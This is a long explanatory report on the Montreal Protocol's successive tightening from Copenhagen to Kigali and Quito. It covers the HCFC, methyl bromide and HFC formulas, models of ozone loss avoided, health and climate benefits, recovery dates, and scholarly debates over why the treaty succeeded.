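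The 3.1 per cent allowance was larger than it looks. HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, has an ozone-depleting potential of only 0.055, so 310 weighted tonnes are about 5,600 actual tonnes. The country could replace more than half its CFCs, tonne for tonne, with HCFC-22. In 1989 the technology panel had expected HCFCs to replace no more than 30 per cent. The allowance covered fewer tonnes of some HCFCs with higher potentials. HCFC-141b, used in insulating foam, has a potential of 0.11, so the same allowance covered only about 2,800 tonnes of it.

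Delegates had agreed on most of this structure beforehand. They settled the 3.1 per cent figure and the 2004 date only when they adopted the amendment at the end of the meeting.

The parties also controlled methyl bromide for the first time. The panel chairs had calculated that a 10 per cent cut in its emissions would quickly lower stratospheric bromine by 1.5 parts per trillion, equivalent to 0.045 to 0.18 parts per billion of chlorine. That was comparable to phasing out CFCs and carbon tetrachloride three years earlier, which would lower chlorine by about 0.16 parts per billion. But nobody knew how much methyl bromide came from natural sources, and many developing countries feared that controls would hurt their farm economies. Some governments wanted a phase-out or deep cuts by 2000, while others wanted to wait for more research. The parties agreed to freeze methyl bromide at 1991 levels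 from 1995, except for quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, and asked the panels for a special report by November 1994.

The parties went much further with hydrobromofluorocarbons, bromine compounds that might have replaced halons, banning them from 1996 except for essential uses. Hardly anyone made them, so there was little industry to object.

The amendment also required the parties to set developing countries' first limits on all these new chemicals by 1 January 1996, using the faster adjustment procedure. A developing country that ratified the amendment therefore accepted control of HCFCs before it knew what its limit would be.

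### Adjustments and amendments since 1992

The parties have changed the limits many times since Copenhagen.

| Meeting | What prompted the change | Route | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1995 | The panels' 1994 reports and the review for developing countries | Adjustment | Lower HCFC cap; an end date for methyl bromide; first HCFC limits for developing countries |
| Montreal, 1997 | Pressure for faster methyl bromide cuts; CFC smuggling | Both | Methyl bromide phase-out brought forward; import and export licences |
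| Beijing, 1999 | CFC production for export to developing countries | Both | End to this production by 2010; limits on HCFC production; a ban on bromochloromethane |
| Montreal, 2007 | Rapid growth of HCFCs in developing countries, and their effect on the climate | Adjustment | Much earlier HCFC cuts, especially for developing countries |
| Kigali, 2016 | Rapid growth of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | Amendment | First limits on HFCs |
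| Quito, 2018 | Remaining needs for HCFCs after 2020 | Adjustment | More permitted uses within the existing limit |

In Vienna, the parties reduced the allowance in the HCFC formula from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent. This lowered the example country's cap from 510 to 480 weighted tonnes and reduced every later limit in proportion. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* also restricts the last 0.5 per cent, allowed from 2020 to 2029, to servicing existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment.

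The Vienna adjustment set a 2010 phase-out of methyl bromide for developed countries, with exemptions for critical agricultural uses. It also lowered the chemical's ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.6. The limits in actual tonnes did not change, because methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group and its base level fell by the same proportion.

Two years later, the parties moved the methyl bromide date to 2005. The United States had pressed for an earlier date because its own law then required a ban in 2001, and American farmers did not want foreign competitors to keep using the pesticide. Developing countries, which had previously faced only a freeze, agreed to phase it out by 2015.

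The licences agreed in 1997 were a response to smuggling, which had grown once developed countries stopped making CFCs. The parties had partly created the opportunity in Copenhagen by deciding that trade in recycled chemicals would not count towards consumption limits, which gave smugglers a reason to label new CFCs as recycled. The United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) therefore requires licences for used and recycled chemicals as well as new ones.

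By the Beijing meeting in 1999, developed countries had stopped using CFCs for most purposes, but their factories could still make up to 15 per cent of their 1986 output for developing countries. The parties replaced this allowance with a limit equal to each producing country's average output for developing countries from 1995 to 1997. They scheduled cuts to 80 per cent of that average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010, when developing countries' permission to use CFCs would also end. A country that had averaged 8,000 tonnes could make 6,400 in 2003 and 1,200 in 2007.

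The 2007 adjustment corrected a weakness in the Vienna limits. Developing countries had agreed to freeze HCFC consumption at its 2015 level from 2016 and to end it in 2040, so a country that consumed more in 2015 would have had a higher limit until 2040. In Montreal in September 2007, the parties changed the base level to the average for 2009 and 2010 and moved the freeze to 2013. They also added cuts of 10 per cent in 2015, 35 per cent in 2020 and 67.5 per cent in 2025, and allowed an average of 2.5 per cent for servicing from 2030 to 2039.

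Suppose a developing country consumed 100 tonnes in 2009 and its use was growing by 10 per cent a year. Under the old rule, it could have consumed 177 tonnes every year from 2016 to 2039, or about 4,250 tonnes in all. Under the new schedule, its base level was 105 tonnes and it could consume about 920 tonnes over the same years. The rules for developed countries changed much less. Their 2010 cut rose from 65 to 75 per cent, and they accepted matching cuts in production.

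The parties needed an amendment to control HFCs, which do not destroy ozone in the way CFCs do but are often powerful greenhouse gases. Demand for HFCs was rising because they were replacing the CFCs and HCFCs that the treaty was phasing out. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, enough to double in five to seven years. Governments took seven years to negotiate limits on HFCs.

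The Kigali formula for HFCs reused an idea from the 1992 HCFC formula by including an allowance based on the previous generation of chemicals. The UK government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024) gives the base level for most developed countries as average HFC consumption in 2011 to 2013 plus 15 per cent of the HCFC base level, both measured in carbon dioxide equivalent. A country with average HFC consumption of 20 million tonnes and an HCFC base level of 10 million tonnes would therefore have a base level of 21.5 million tonnes. Kigali does not require a complete phase-out. Developed countries must cut by 85 per cent by 2036, most developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045, and a smaller group of developing countries by 85 per cent by 2047.

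### Can an adjustment loosen a limit?

The Quito adjustment of 2018 is the best test of whether the treaty's limits can only become stricter. The Vienna adjustment had restricted developed countries' last 0.5 per cent of HCFCs to servicing existing cooling equipment. In Quito, the parties added servicing existing fire-fighting equipment, solvents for making rocket engines, and medical sprays for treating burns. They gave developing countries the same additional uses for the 2030s.

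This adjustment loosened the controls very slightly, so adjustments can legally loosen controls as well as tighten them. The parties kept the 0.5 per cent limit, which comes to 2.4 weighted tonnes a year for the example country. Actual consumption could still rise, because a country that did not need its whole allowance for cooling equipment could now use the rest for something else. The original Copenhagen text had left the uses of the 0.5 per cent open, so at Quito the parties partly reversed a restriction they had added in 1995.

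Other adjustments had already relaxed some controls, so a parliament would have been wrong as early as 1990 to assume that every adjustment would be stricter in every respect. The London adjustment that year removed the 20 per cent CFC cut due in 1993, which allowed a temporary increase. It also set the CFC limit at zero from 2000, with no exemption for developed countries' own essential uses. The Copenhagen adjustment moved the zero limit forward to 1996 but let the parties permit such uses. CFC inhalers for asthma could therefore remain legal after 2000, which the London text would not have allowed.

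The treaty's wording gives some support to this practice. The parties' formal decisions refer to "adjustments and reductions", which suggests that an adjustment need not be a reduction. Article 2(9) does not ban a large loosening of the limits, and the same majorities that can tighten a limit could loosen it. A party could argue that the treaty's stated aim of eliminating these chemicals rules out a large loosening, and that argument might carry weight in a negotiation.

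The schedules are hard to loosen in practice because each agreed cut takes effect automatically unless the parties agree to change it. A country that wants to relax the schedule has to persuade the others, while a country that wants to keep it only has to withhold its agreement. Companies that have invested in substitutes also have a reason to oppose any relaxation. But disagreement also prevents the cuts from being sped up, so it does not always help the ozone layer.

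### Where the HFC limits stand in late 2026

By November 2026, 22 parties had not ratified the Kigali Amendment, so a faster HFC schedule would not bind them. According to allAfrica, five of them were in Africa: Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan.

The Ozone Secretariat reported in October 2026 that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Almost all parties had met their first targets. This is encouraging, but it is only one year of decline. Consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023, just after the three years used to set the base level for most of them. Some importers may have bought extra HFCs in those years to secure a higher limit, which would make the later fall look larger. Emissions will also take longer to fall than consumption.

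No party appears to have formally proposed faster HFC cuts. A proposal for the November 2026 meeting would have had to reach all parties by early May, but neither IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) nor the Ozone Secretariat's account of the November decisions mentions one. Two days after the November meeting ended, ministers, companies and campaign groups promised in Kigali to implement the amendment faster, according to RNA News' *Global partners push to accelerate Kigali Amendment implementation to limit warming* (2026). That promise does not change any country's limits.

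In *10 Years After Kigali*, campaigners Kaur, Doniger and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should start thinking about ways to speed up the transition.

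## How much ozone loss did the tightening prevent?

The largest figures quoted for the Montreal Protocol compare today's limits with a world that never controlled CFCs, so they measure the benefit of the whole treaty. The tightening that began in London prevented a smaller loss, because the 1987 limits would already have slowed the growth of chlorine. But chlorine would still have risen under those limits, and the ozone layer could not have recovered.

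### Counting chlorine and bromine together

To compare versions of the treaty, scientists need one number for all the gases. They use *equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine*, which combines the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere according to their power to destroy ozone:

equivalent chlorine = Σ (n × f × c) for chlorine gases + 60 × Σ (n × f × c) for bromine gases

Here *n* is the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in each molecule, and *c* is the gas's concentration near the ground a few years earlier, since air takes that long to reach the stratosphere. *f* is the fraction of the gas that has broken down and released those atoms. The factor of 60 is included because a bromine atom destroys about 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom.

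Suppose the air contains 500 parts per trillion of a CFC with two chlorine atoms, and half of it has broken down. The CFC contributes 500 × 2 × 0.5 = 500. A halon with one bromine atom, at 5 parts per trillion and also half broken down, contributes 60 × 5 × 1 × 0.5 = 150, where 60 is the weight of a bromine atom relative to a chlorine atom. The halon counts for almost a third as much as the CFC, even though its concentration is a hundred times lower.

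### Which version made chlorine fall?

UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999) compares the path of equivalent chlorine under successive versions of the treaty.

| Limits in force | Projected path of equivalent chlorine |
|---|---|
| No treaty | About five times the 1999 level by 2050, and still rising |
| Montreal, 1987 | Slower growth, with no recovery |
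| London, 1990 | Much slower growth from 2000 to 2040, with faster growth possible later |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | A peak followed by a fall, with renewed growth possible much later |
| Vienna, 1995 | A peak and a lasting fall, if every country complies |

Copenhagen was therefore the first version under which chlorine would peak, and Vienna the first under which it would not rise again later. This seems to contradict the forecast that delegates had in 1991, in which chlorine peaked around 2000 even under the London limits and fell to 2 parts per billion by 2066. The forecasts probably differ in how they treat the gases that London left uncontrolled. For chlorine to fall that far, the 1991 forecast must have assumed that HCFC use would eventually stop growing, which the London limits did not require.

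The combined amount of chlorine and bromine in the lower atmosphere peaked in about 1994, before the 1996 deadline for CFCs. Most of the initial decline came from a drop in methyl chloroform, which is short-lived. Chlorine from CFCs was still rising slightly when the panels reported in 1998.

By a rough calculation, the 1987 limits account for about 10 parts per billion of the chlorine avoided in 2050, and the later tightening accounts for another 6. Without the Protocol, the level in 2050 would be around 18 parts per billion, which is five times the 1999 level, taken here as the peak of about 3.6. The 1989 draft synthesis forecast about 8 for 2050 under the 1987 limits, and the current limits should bring the level down to about 2. The split is only approximate because the calculation mixes total chlorine with equivalent chlorine, and the 1989 forecast assumed that every country would join.

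By the late 1990s, further tightening could prevent little additional ozone loss. The panels calculated that ending all HCFC emissions in 2004 would avoid 5 per cent of the remaining cumulative loss, and that ending CFC and carbon tetrachloride production that year would avoid 2.5 per cent. Most of the future damage would come from gases already in the air or in old equipment.

### Models of a world without the treaty

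In *What would have happened to the ozone layer...?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated the atmosphere up to 2065 with production of ozone-depleting chemicals growing by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, global ozone fell 17 per cent below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67 per cent below it by 2065. By 2060, summer levels of sunburning ultraviolet radiation had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes.

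The loss sped up because ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight. As ozone disappeared, the stratosphere cooled and the winds changed. More air rose over the tropics, which also cooled the lower stratosphere there. In about 2053, it became cold enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. Ozone in that layer, which had been steady until then, fell almost to zero within five years.

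Prather, Midgley and Rowland (1996) made an earlier estimate in *The ozone layer*, assuming growth of about 5 to 7 per cent a year. Their model could not represent the effect of ozone loss on temperature and winds, so they stopped it when the simulated global loss reached 10 per cent, in 1999. In 2008, Morgenstern and colleagues used a newer model but fixed chlorine at 9 parts per billion, the level they expected for about 2030.

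In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) instead started the 3 per cent growth in 1987 and stopped in 2013. They ran their model with the actual weather from those years, which let them compare particular years with observations.

| Study | Growth without a treaty | Ozone loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prather and colleagues | About 5–7% a year from 1974 | 10% worldwide by 1999 |
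| Morgenstern and colleagues | Chlorine fixed at 9 parts per billion | A further 20% or more in both polar regions |
| Newman and colleagues | 3% a year from 1974 | 17% worldwide by 2020, 67% by 2065 |
| Chipperfield and colleagues | 3% a year from 1987 | About 15% over northern middle latitudes by 2013 |

The Arctic winter of 2010–11 was unusually cold. Ozone there fell to about 230 Dobson units, the standard measure of how much ozone lies overhead, just above the 220 that defines an ozone hole. In the simulation without the treaty, it fell below 120, and the hole covered nearly 20 million square kilometres, about as much as the Antarctic hole did in the 1990s. The simulated Antarctic hole was about 40 per cent larger by 2013. Simulated annual ultraviolet levels at noon in 2011 were 8 to 12 per cent higher in the populated parts of Australia and New Zealand, and over 14 per cent higher in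 Britain.

Ultraviolet measurements support the models' results for the world with the treaty, the only results that can be checked directly. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) reports that peak daily ultraviolet levels at clean-air sites had stayed almost constant for about 20 years. According to its models, without the treaty these levels would have risen by about 20 per cent at middle latitudes since the early 1990s, and would have roughly quadrupled by 2100. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* (2023), from the treaty's effects panel, adds that the measured trends matched the models that included the treaty. Good instruments were not in place before the early 1990s, so nobody measured the increase that probably occurred in the 1980s.

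All these studies compare no controls with the full set of controls. None ran the 1987 limits as a separate case, so their results allow only a guess at the effect of the tightening. In the simulation by Newman and colleagues, chlorine in the upper stratosphere reached 9 parts per billion in about 2019, when the simulated world had lost about 17 per cent of its ozone. The 1987 limits would have led to about 8 parts per billion by 2050, which suggests a global loss somewhat below 17 per cent. That would be several times the loss of recent decades, but far less severe than the collapse in the simulations.

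### What if CFC use had slowed anyway?

Growth of 3 per cent a year seems cautious, since CFC production had been growing by 12 to 17 per cent a year before 1974, but the estimated benefit also depends on when the scenario starts. Newman and colleagues (2008) explained in their preprint that their scenario leaves out Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning. That warning led to bans on CFC spray cans and slowed the growth of CFC use well before any treaty. The study's figures therefore combine the benefits of the science and the early national bans with those of the treaty. Chipperfield and colleagues started their scenario in 1987, which suits the question better.

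Chipperfield and colleagues also thought it "quite unlikely" that emissions would have grown unchecked until mid-century, because evidence of damage would have built up. This seems right, since a large ozone hole over the Arctic in 2011 would have alarmed northern governments at least as much as the Antarctic one did in 1985. The 67 per cent loss is best read as a description of what CFCs could do, and the preprint acknowledges that nobody can predict how high concentrations would have gone.

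The concentration prevented depends heavily on how fast emissions would otherwise have grown. A simple calculation shows this for the long-lived gas from the earlier example, with yearly losses of 1 per cent and 1987 emissions equal to 4 per cent of the amount in the air. The concentration in 2050 is 0.65 times its 1987 level if the world phases out emissions evenly over ten years, and 1.47 times if it only halves them immediately. The table compares these results with different trends in emissions. Its last two columns give the concentration prevented by 2050, in multiples of the 1987 level.

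| Yearly trend without a treaty | Concentration in 2050 (1987 = 1) | Prevented by the whole treaty | Prevented by moving from a halving to a phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% growth | 6.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| 1% growth | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| No growth | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 3% decline | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The estimated benefit of the whole treaty varies about ninefold with the assumed trend. The benefit of the tightening varies much less, because the 1987 limits would have held emissions to half their old level however fast demand grew. The last row is the exception, because emissions there fall below the limit on their own after about 23 years. That row assumes companies would have abandoned CFCs that quickly without stricter rules, which may not be true, but even then the phase-out makes a noticeable difference.

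The example overstates what the 1987 text would have achieved because it assumes that the whole world halved its emissions immediately. In fact, developing countries could increase theirs for a decade, and some large countries had not joined. The actual gain from tightening was therefore probably larger than the last column suggests, and it depended partly on growth in those countries.

Slower growth would also have made the worst outcomes much less likely. By the same arithmetic, frozen emissions would have brought total chlorine to 6 or 7 parts per billion in 2050, below the level at which Newman and colleagues found a 17 per cent loss. Antarctica would have had an ozone hole every spring, but the tropical ozone collapse of the 2050s would have come much later, if at all.

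### Skin cancers avoided

The most widely cited health estimate comes from a US Environmental Protection Agency model. According to the effects panel's 2020 update, *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate change*, the agency estimated that the treaty will prevent 11 million cases of melanoma, 432 million cases of the more common and less deadly keratinocyte cancer, and 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer.

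These numbers cover only the United States, but they include everyone born there between 1890 and 2100. The model assumes that the time people spend in the sun, the way doctors look for skin cancer, and the population's mix of skin types do not change. *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* describes these as important limitations. They could matter a great deal over two centuries, since people might well have stayed indoors or used more sunscreen if the sun had become twice as harmful.

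Chipperfield and colleagues report a much smaller estimate by van Dijk and colleagues, that the treaty will have prevented very roughly 2 million skin cancer cases by 2030, with about 14 per cent fewer cases a year. This is consistent with the larger estimate because skin cancer appears decades after the exposure that causes it, so most of the avoided cases would occur well after 2030. For the same reason, UNEP expected the extra cancers from past ozone loss to peak as late as 2060, long after the peak in chlorine.

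The evidence for the effect of the tightening alone is a graph in UNEP's 1999 synthesis that shows skin cancer rates under each version of the treaty. Without any treaty, the rate climbs steeply during the twenty-first century. The 1987 limits slow the increase but do not reverse it, because ozone never recovers under them.

### Warming avoided

CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. ThePrint's *Earth's ozone layer on way to recovery, finds UN report* gives the 2022 scientific assessment's estimate that the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals will avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century. This estimate also depends on how much growth is assumed without the cuts. Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that if CFC use had grown unrestrained by 3 per cent a year from 1974, it would have added 0.8 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2010. At 7 per cent a year, it would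 have added 1.6 watts.

The Kigali Amendment should avoid a further 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The two figures have different end dates, so adding them would be misleading. In November 2026 Megumi Seki, the head of the treaty's secretariat, gave a figure of up to 1°C by the end of the century, but according to the Ozone Secretariat's account, this includes warming avoided through more efficient cooling equipment.

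### When will the ozone layer recover?

By the 2022 assessment, chlorine had fallen 11.5 per cent from its 1993 peak and bromine 14.5 per cent from its 1999 peak, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066* reported. Carbon News gives the assessment's dates for ozone to return to its 1980 level if current policies continue:

| Region | Expected recovery |
|---|---|
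| Antarctic | About 2066 |
| Arctic | 2045 |
| Rest of the world | 2040 |

The science panel's 2026 assessment may change these dates. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has put the executive summary online, and the full report is due at the end of December 2026. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes warnings from other recent research that emissions from chemical manufacturing and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

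The ozone hole's size in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, and the mass of missing ozone at its peak was more than 25 per cent below the 1990 to 2010 average, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong ring of polar winds, which enlarged the area of very cold air. If chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels, the same weather would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles (roughly 10 to 20 per cent) larger.

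## Was it the treaty's design or favourable circumstances?

In 1987 governments could barely agree to halve their CFC use, but in 1992 they agreed to end it by 1996. Some scholars credit the treaty's design, especially its standing panels and binding adjustments. Others think the circumstances were unusually good because a few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and the United States stood to gain from acting. Anyone who wants to copy the treaty needs to know which explanation is right, because they can copy only its design.

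### A cheap problem to solve

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compares the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. As Orszag and Dinan summarise the contrast, the United States supported limits on CFCs early and strongly but has generally opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain did roughly the reverse. Sunstein attributes this difference to each treaty's costs and benefits for the two countries. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the benefits of CFC limits, mostly from avoided cancers, far exceeded the costs to industry. Sunstein concludes that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone.

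Daniel Magraw objected that this comparison plays down the differences between the two problems, and that cost-benefit analysis is not a reliable method. The objection has some force for climate change, but for CFCs the estimated gap was so wide that large errors would not have changed the answer. However, Sunstein's argument explains why the United States wanted a treaty in 1987 better than it explains why the treaty was later tightened. In three years, the European Community went from offering a 20 per cent cut to wanting a phase-out by 1997, so its view of its own interests must have changed.

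The economist Scott Barrett made a more general argument in 1994. Suppose ten countries each decide whether to cut their emissions, and each country's cut gives all ten a benefit of $1 million. If a cut costs $2 million, no country gains by acting alone. If all ten cut, each comes out $8 million ahead, but a country that left the cutting to the other nine would come out $9 million ahead. A treaty would therefore be very useful but hard to hold together. If a cut costs only $500,000, every country will make it anyway, so a treaty could easily attract all ten but would change nothing. Barrett inferred that the Montreal Protocol, with its many members, may not have achieved much more than countries would have achieved separately.

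Luck also played a part. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that the outcome in 1987 was uncertain until the last minute. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) recounts two events from his story. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his own administration and approved the agreement. Britain, the most prominent European opponent, gave up the presidency of the European Community, which left West Germany, Denmark and Belgium to lead for Europe.

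### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

Economists have tested Barrett's conclusion in two ways, with opposite results. If governments were only following their own interests, their emission cuts before the treaty took effect should depend on things like how rich their countries were. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found this pattern in cuts made in the late 1980s. National income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation.

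Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, found that most of the emission figures were estimates that filled gaps in the record, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to UNEP. The method used to fill the gaps seems to have produced the link with income. In the extreme case, an analyst who estimates missing emissions from national income will find that income predicts emissions. When Wagner repeated the test with UNEP's figures, the link did not hold.

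Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time had only the older data to respond to. This is a fair point about what governments believed, but the test was about how much they cut, and the reported figures seem better evidence of that. The dispute concerns the modest cuts of the late 1980s, so even if Murdoch and Sandler are right, it would not show that countries would have phased out CFCs on their own.

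Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, estimated how CFC production changed as countries grew richer. They used data from about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, when each government set its own CFC policy. Production per head rose with income until a country reached about $16,000 per person in 1986 dollars, and then began to fall. Only the richest countries had reached that level. From this pattern, Swanson and Mason projected that world production would have tripled in fifty years without the treaty.

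Tripling in fifty years means average growth of 2.2 per cent a year, somewhat below the 3 per cent assumed in most of the atmospheric models. The projection's obvious weakness is that it assumes governments would have kept behaving as they did before anyone had explained the ozone hole, when they would surely have reacted to worse damage. Still, the result suggests how Sunstein and the treaty's defenders could both be right. The United States may have had enough reason to cut alone, while most of the growth that the treaty prevented would have come from countries that lacked such a reason.

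### Were the substitutes already there?

Many accounts hold that companies accepted limits only because they already had substitutes to sell. Jehn (2026) writes that the major producers changed their minds only after substitutes were found, and that DuPont then pushed for regulation because it was well placed to sell them. There is evidence for this. In the late 1970s DuPont had a quarter of the world CFC market, according to Dialogue Earth, and in 1980 it patented a process for making HFC-134a, which later became the leading alternative.

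But a patented process does not mean a product is ready to sell. Chemists had known of most of the candidate molecules for decades, yet companies still lacked evidence that the molecules were safe to breathe, a cheap way to make them in bulk, and equipment that could run on them. Manufacturers stopped this research around 1981 because the substitutes would cost far more than CFCs and no regulation seemed imminent.

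Dugoua measured when the work started again by counting the American patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 molecules. All 14 are HCFCs or HFCs that scientists and industry experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Before the treaty, the average molecule appeared in 5.4 new patents a year, with no upward trend.

Patents on all kinds of chemicals might have increased after 1987, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with 28 hazardous air pollutants. Dugoua chose these industrial chemicals, which have no link to ozone, because their patent counts had followed a similar trend until 1987. Compared with them, the average substitute gained 21 extra patents a year from 1988 to 1992, an increase of almost 400 per cent.

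This method counts a patent once for every substitute it mentions, and about 40 per cent of the patents mention more than one. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 molecules as a single unit and compared them with a weighted mix of pollutants whose record matched theirs up to 1985. This comparison showed 84 extra patents a year, an increase of about 135 per cent, and a rise of about 177 per cent in scientific articles. These smaller estimates are still large, and they are probably the better ones.

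Dugoua found that monthly patent applications for substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed in September 1987. If companies had developed substitutes in secret and waited for the treaty before patenting them, applications should have jumped in those months as each company rushed to file before its competitors. Of the 566 companies that patented substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before. Two American producers, DuPont and Allied, had a head start, since within weeks of the signing both applied for patents that other inventors later cited often. But most of their heavily cited patents date from 1989 to 1991.

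The study gives weaker evidence about what caused the increase. The increase became statistically clear in 1989, before the London meeting, so the later limits cannot explain why it began. But Dugoua dates the scientific finding that CFCs caused the ozone hole to March 1988, and companies may have responded to that. To test for consumer pressure, Dugoua looked separately at six substitutes used only in industrial processes that shoppers never see, and patents on almost all of them rose sharply too. Consumer pressure is therefore an unlikely explanation, but manufacturers may still have read the science and expected national bans with or without a treaty.

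The patents also cover only part of the change. The American think tank C2ES (2015) reports that recycling, lower emissions and methods that need no similar chemical replaced up to 85 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. So the users of CFCs, such as electronics firms and foam makers, made much of this change themselves, and DuPont's new molecules were essential mainly for refrigeration and air conditioning.

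### What the producers wanted

DuPont and its British competitor ICI first opposed a binding treaty but later supported one (Falkner, 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), industry's opposition weakened once companies recognised that controls were inevitable, and they then looked for commercial success in the alternatives.

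The companies were few and large, which helped. By one count, only 15 companies made ozone-depleting chemicals. DuPont made about half of the CFCs sold in the United States, but CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue in 1986, so losing them would not threaten the company. A treaty that had to close thousands of small firms, or one firm's entire business, would have met a different kind of resistance.

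The producers' interest in substitutes depended on regulation, however, because CFCs were much cheaper. DuPont could profit from its substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs, preferably for its competitors as well. The companies already had their laboratories and market share, but the treaty gave them a reason to use both to replace CFCs.

### How one deadline leads to the next

Edward Parson, who wrote a detailed history of the ozone negotiations, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), sets out the central argument about the technology panel in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Regulators need an industry's best engineers to find out how far it can cut its use of a chemical. But a company has little reason to lend its engineers, since their advice may lead to stricter rules for it.

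Two American assessments in 1979 had this problem. The Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by 25 per cent at most, at any price, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the maximum at 50 per cent. Governments that wanted deeper cuts could not rebut these figures, because the companies held the knowledge needed to do so.

Ten years later, the treaty's technology panel thought that 95 to 98 per cent was possible by 2000. The estimates are not strictly comparable, since the earlier ones covered one country that had already banned most CFC spray cans. But new technology cannot explain much of the difference, because manufacturers had stopped their research for most of that decade.

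Parson attributes the change to the 50 per cent cut agreed in 1987. American users had already given up CFCs in spray cans, the one large use that was easy to replace, so the cut threatened refrigeration, foams and solvents. An electronics firm that expected to lose CFC-113 now wanted a replacement quickly. On the panel, its engineers could work with specialists from competing firms without breaking competition law, and could learn which products would soon be in demand. Even the largest companies could not assemble such a group alone.

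The panel's discussions therefore produced solutions as well as estimates, so a credible deadline could lead to a stricter one. Members told others in their industries what worked, companies cut faster than the law required, and the panel could truthfully report that a larger cut was feasible. Governments then adopted a stricter limit, which gave the remaining users a reason to join in.

The organisers also took care over whose interests the panel represented. They excluded experts from CFC manufacturers from the first round and admitted them only in 1990, because negotiators distrusted these companies after years of obstruction. The panel included both sellers of alternatives, who wanted a fast phase-out, and the firms that would have to pay for it.

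Parson also describes two situations in which the process fails. When companies thought they could block further controls, they did not send their best people, and the resulting reports were weak and easier to dispute. When a finding could make or ruin a particular firm, experts kept what they knew to themselves. The panel therefore needed the threat of regulation to produce the advice that regulators relied on, so it could strengthen a deadline but could hardly have replaced one.

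Dugoua uses this feedback to answer Barrett. Suppose, in the ten-country example, that a first cut is cheap but a second costs $2 million, so no country will make it. If companies learn enough from the first cut to lower the cost of the second to $900,000, every country gains from making it. The treaty's modest first step therefore made a larger one affordable, which a theory with fixed costs leaves out.

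If countries would have made the cheap first cut anyway, companies might have learned the same things without a treaty. Dugoua replies that the treaty bound all the competing firms at once and came with trade penalties, so a company could count on a large market for its substitute. The record before 1987 gives this some support. The United States and a few other countries banned CFC spray cans in the 1970s, when the same companies already knew the same chemistry, but patents on the 14 substitutes stayed flat.

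### Experts and the framing of the problem

The political scientist Peter Haas gives more weight to people than to companies. He argued in 1992 that a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials, many of them at UNEP and the EPA, shared a view of the problem and pressed it on their governments from inside. Insiders tend to agree. The *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* credits "amazing individuals" and says that expert advice reached the parties unedited. The panels' full reports did, but delegates edited the joint summary in Nairobi in 1989.

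Karen Litfin objected in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that agreement among scientists does not settle policy, because somebody has to decide how to present the findings. Officials who moved between science and government chose to discuss the amount of chlorine in the air as well as predicted ozone loss. This mattered because a 50 per cent cut looked like more than enough in the ozone models of 1987, but inadequate in forecasts of chlorine.

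Haas and Litfin explain well why governments came to want a phase-out, which they already did in Helsinki, before the panels had finished their joint draft. The two write less about how governments came to believe they could afford one.

### Why countries joined and complied

Even when a treaty costs most members little, each country has some reason to stay outside. Barrett credits the treaty's trade measures with solving this problem. Members may not trade controlled chemicals with non-members, and trade in products that contain them, such as refrigerators, is also restricted. The parties also threatened to ban goods made with these chemicals but not containing them, which could have included electronics. Without such rules, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and exported from there.

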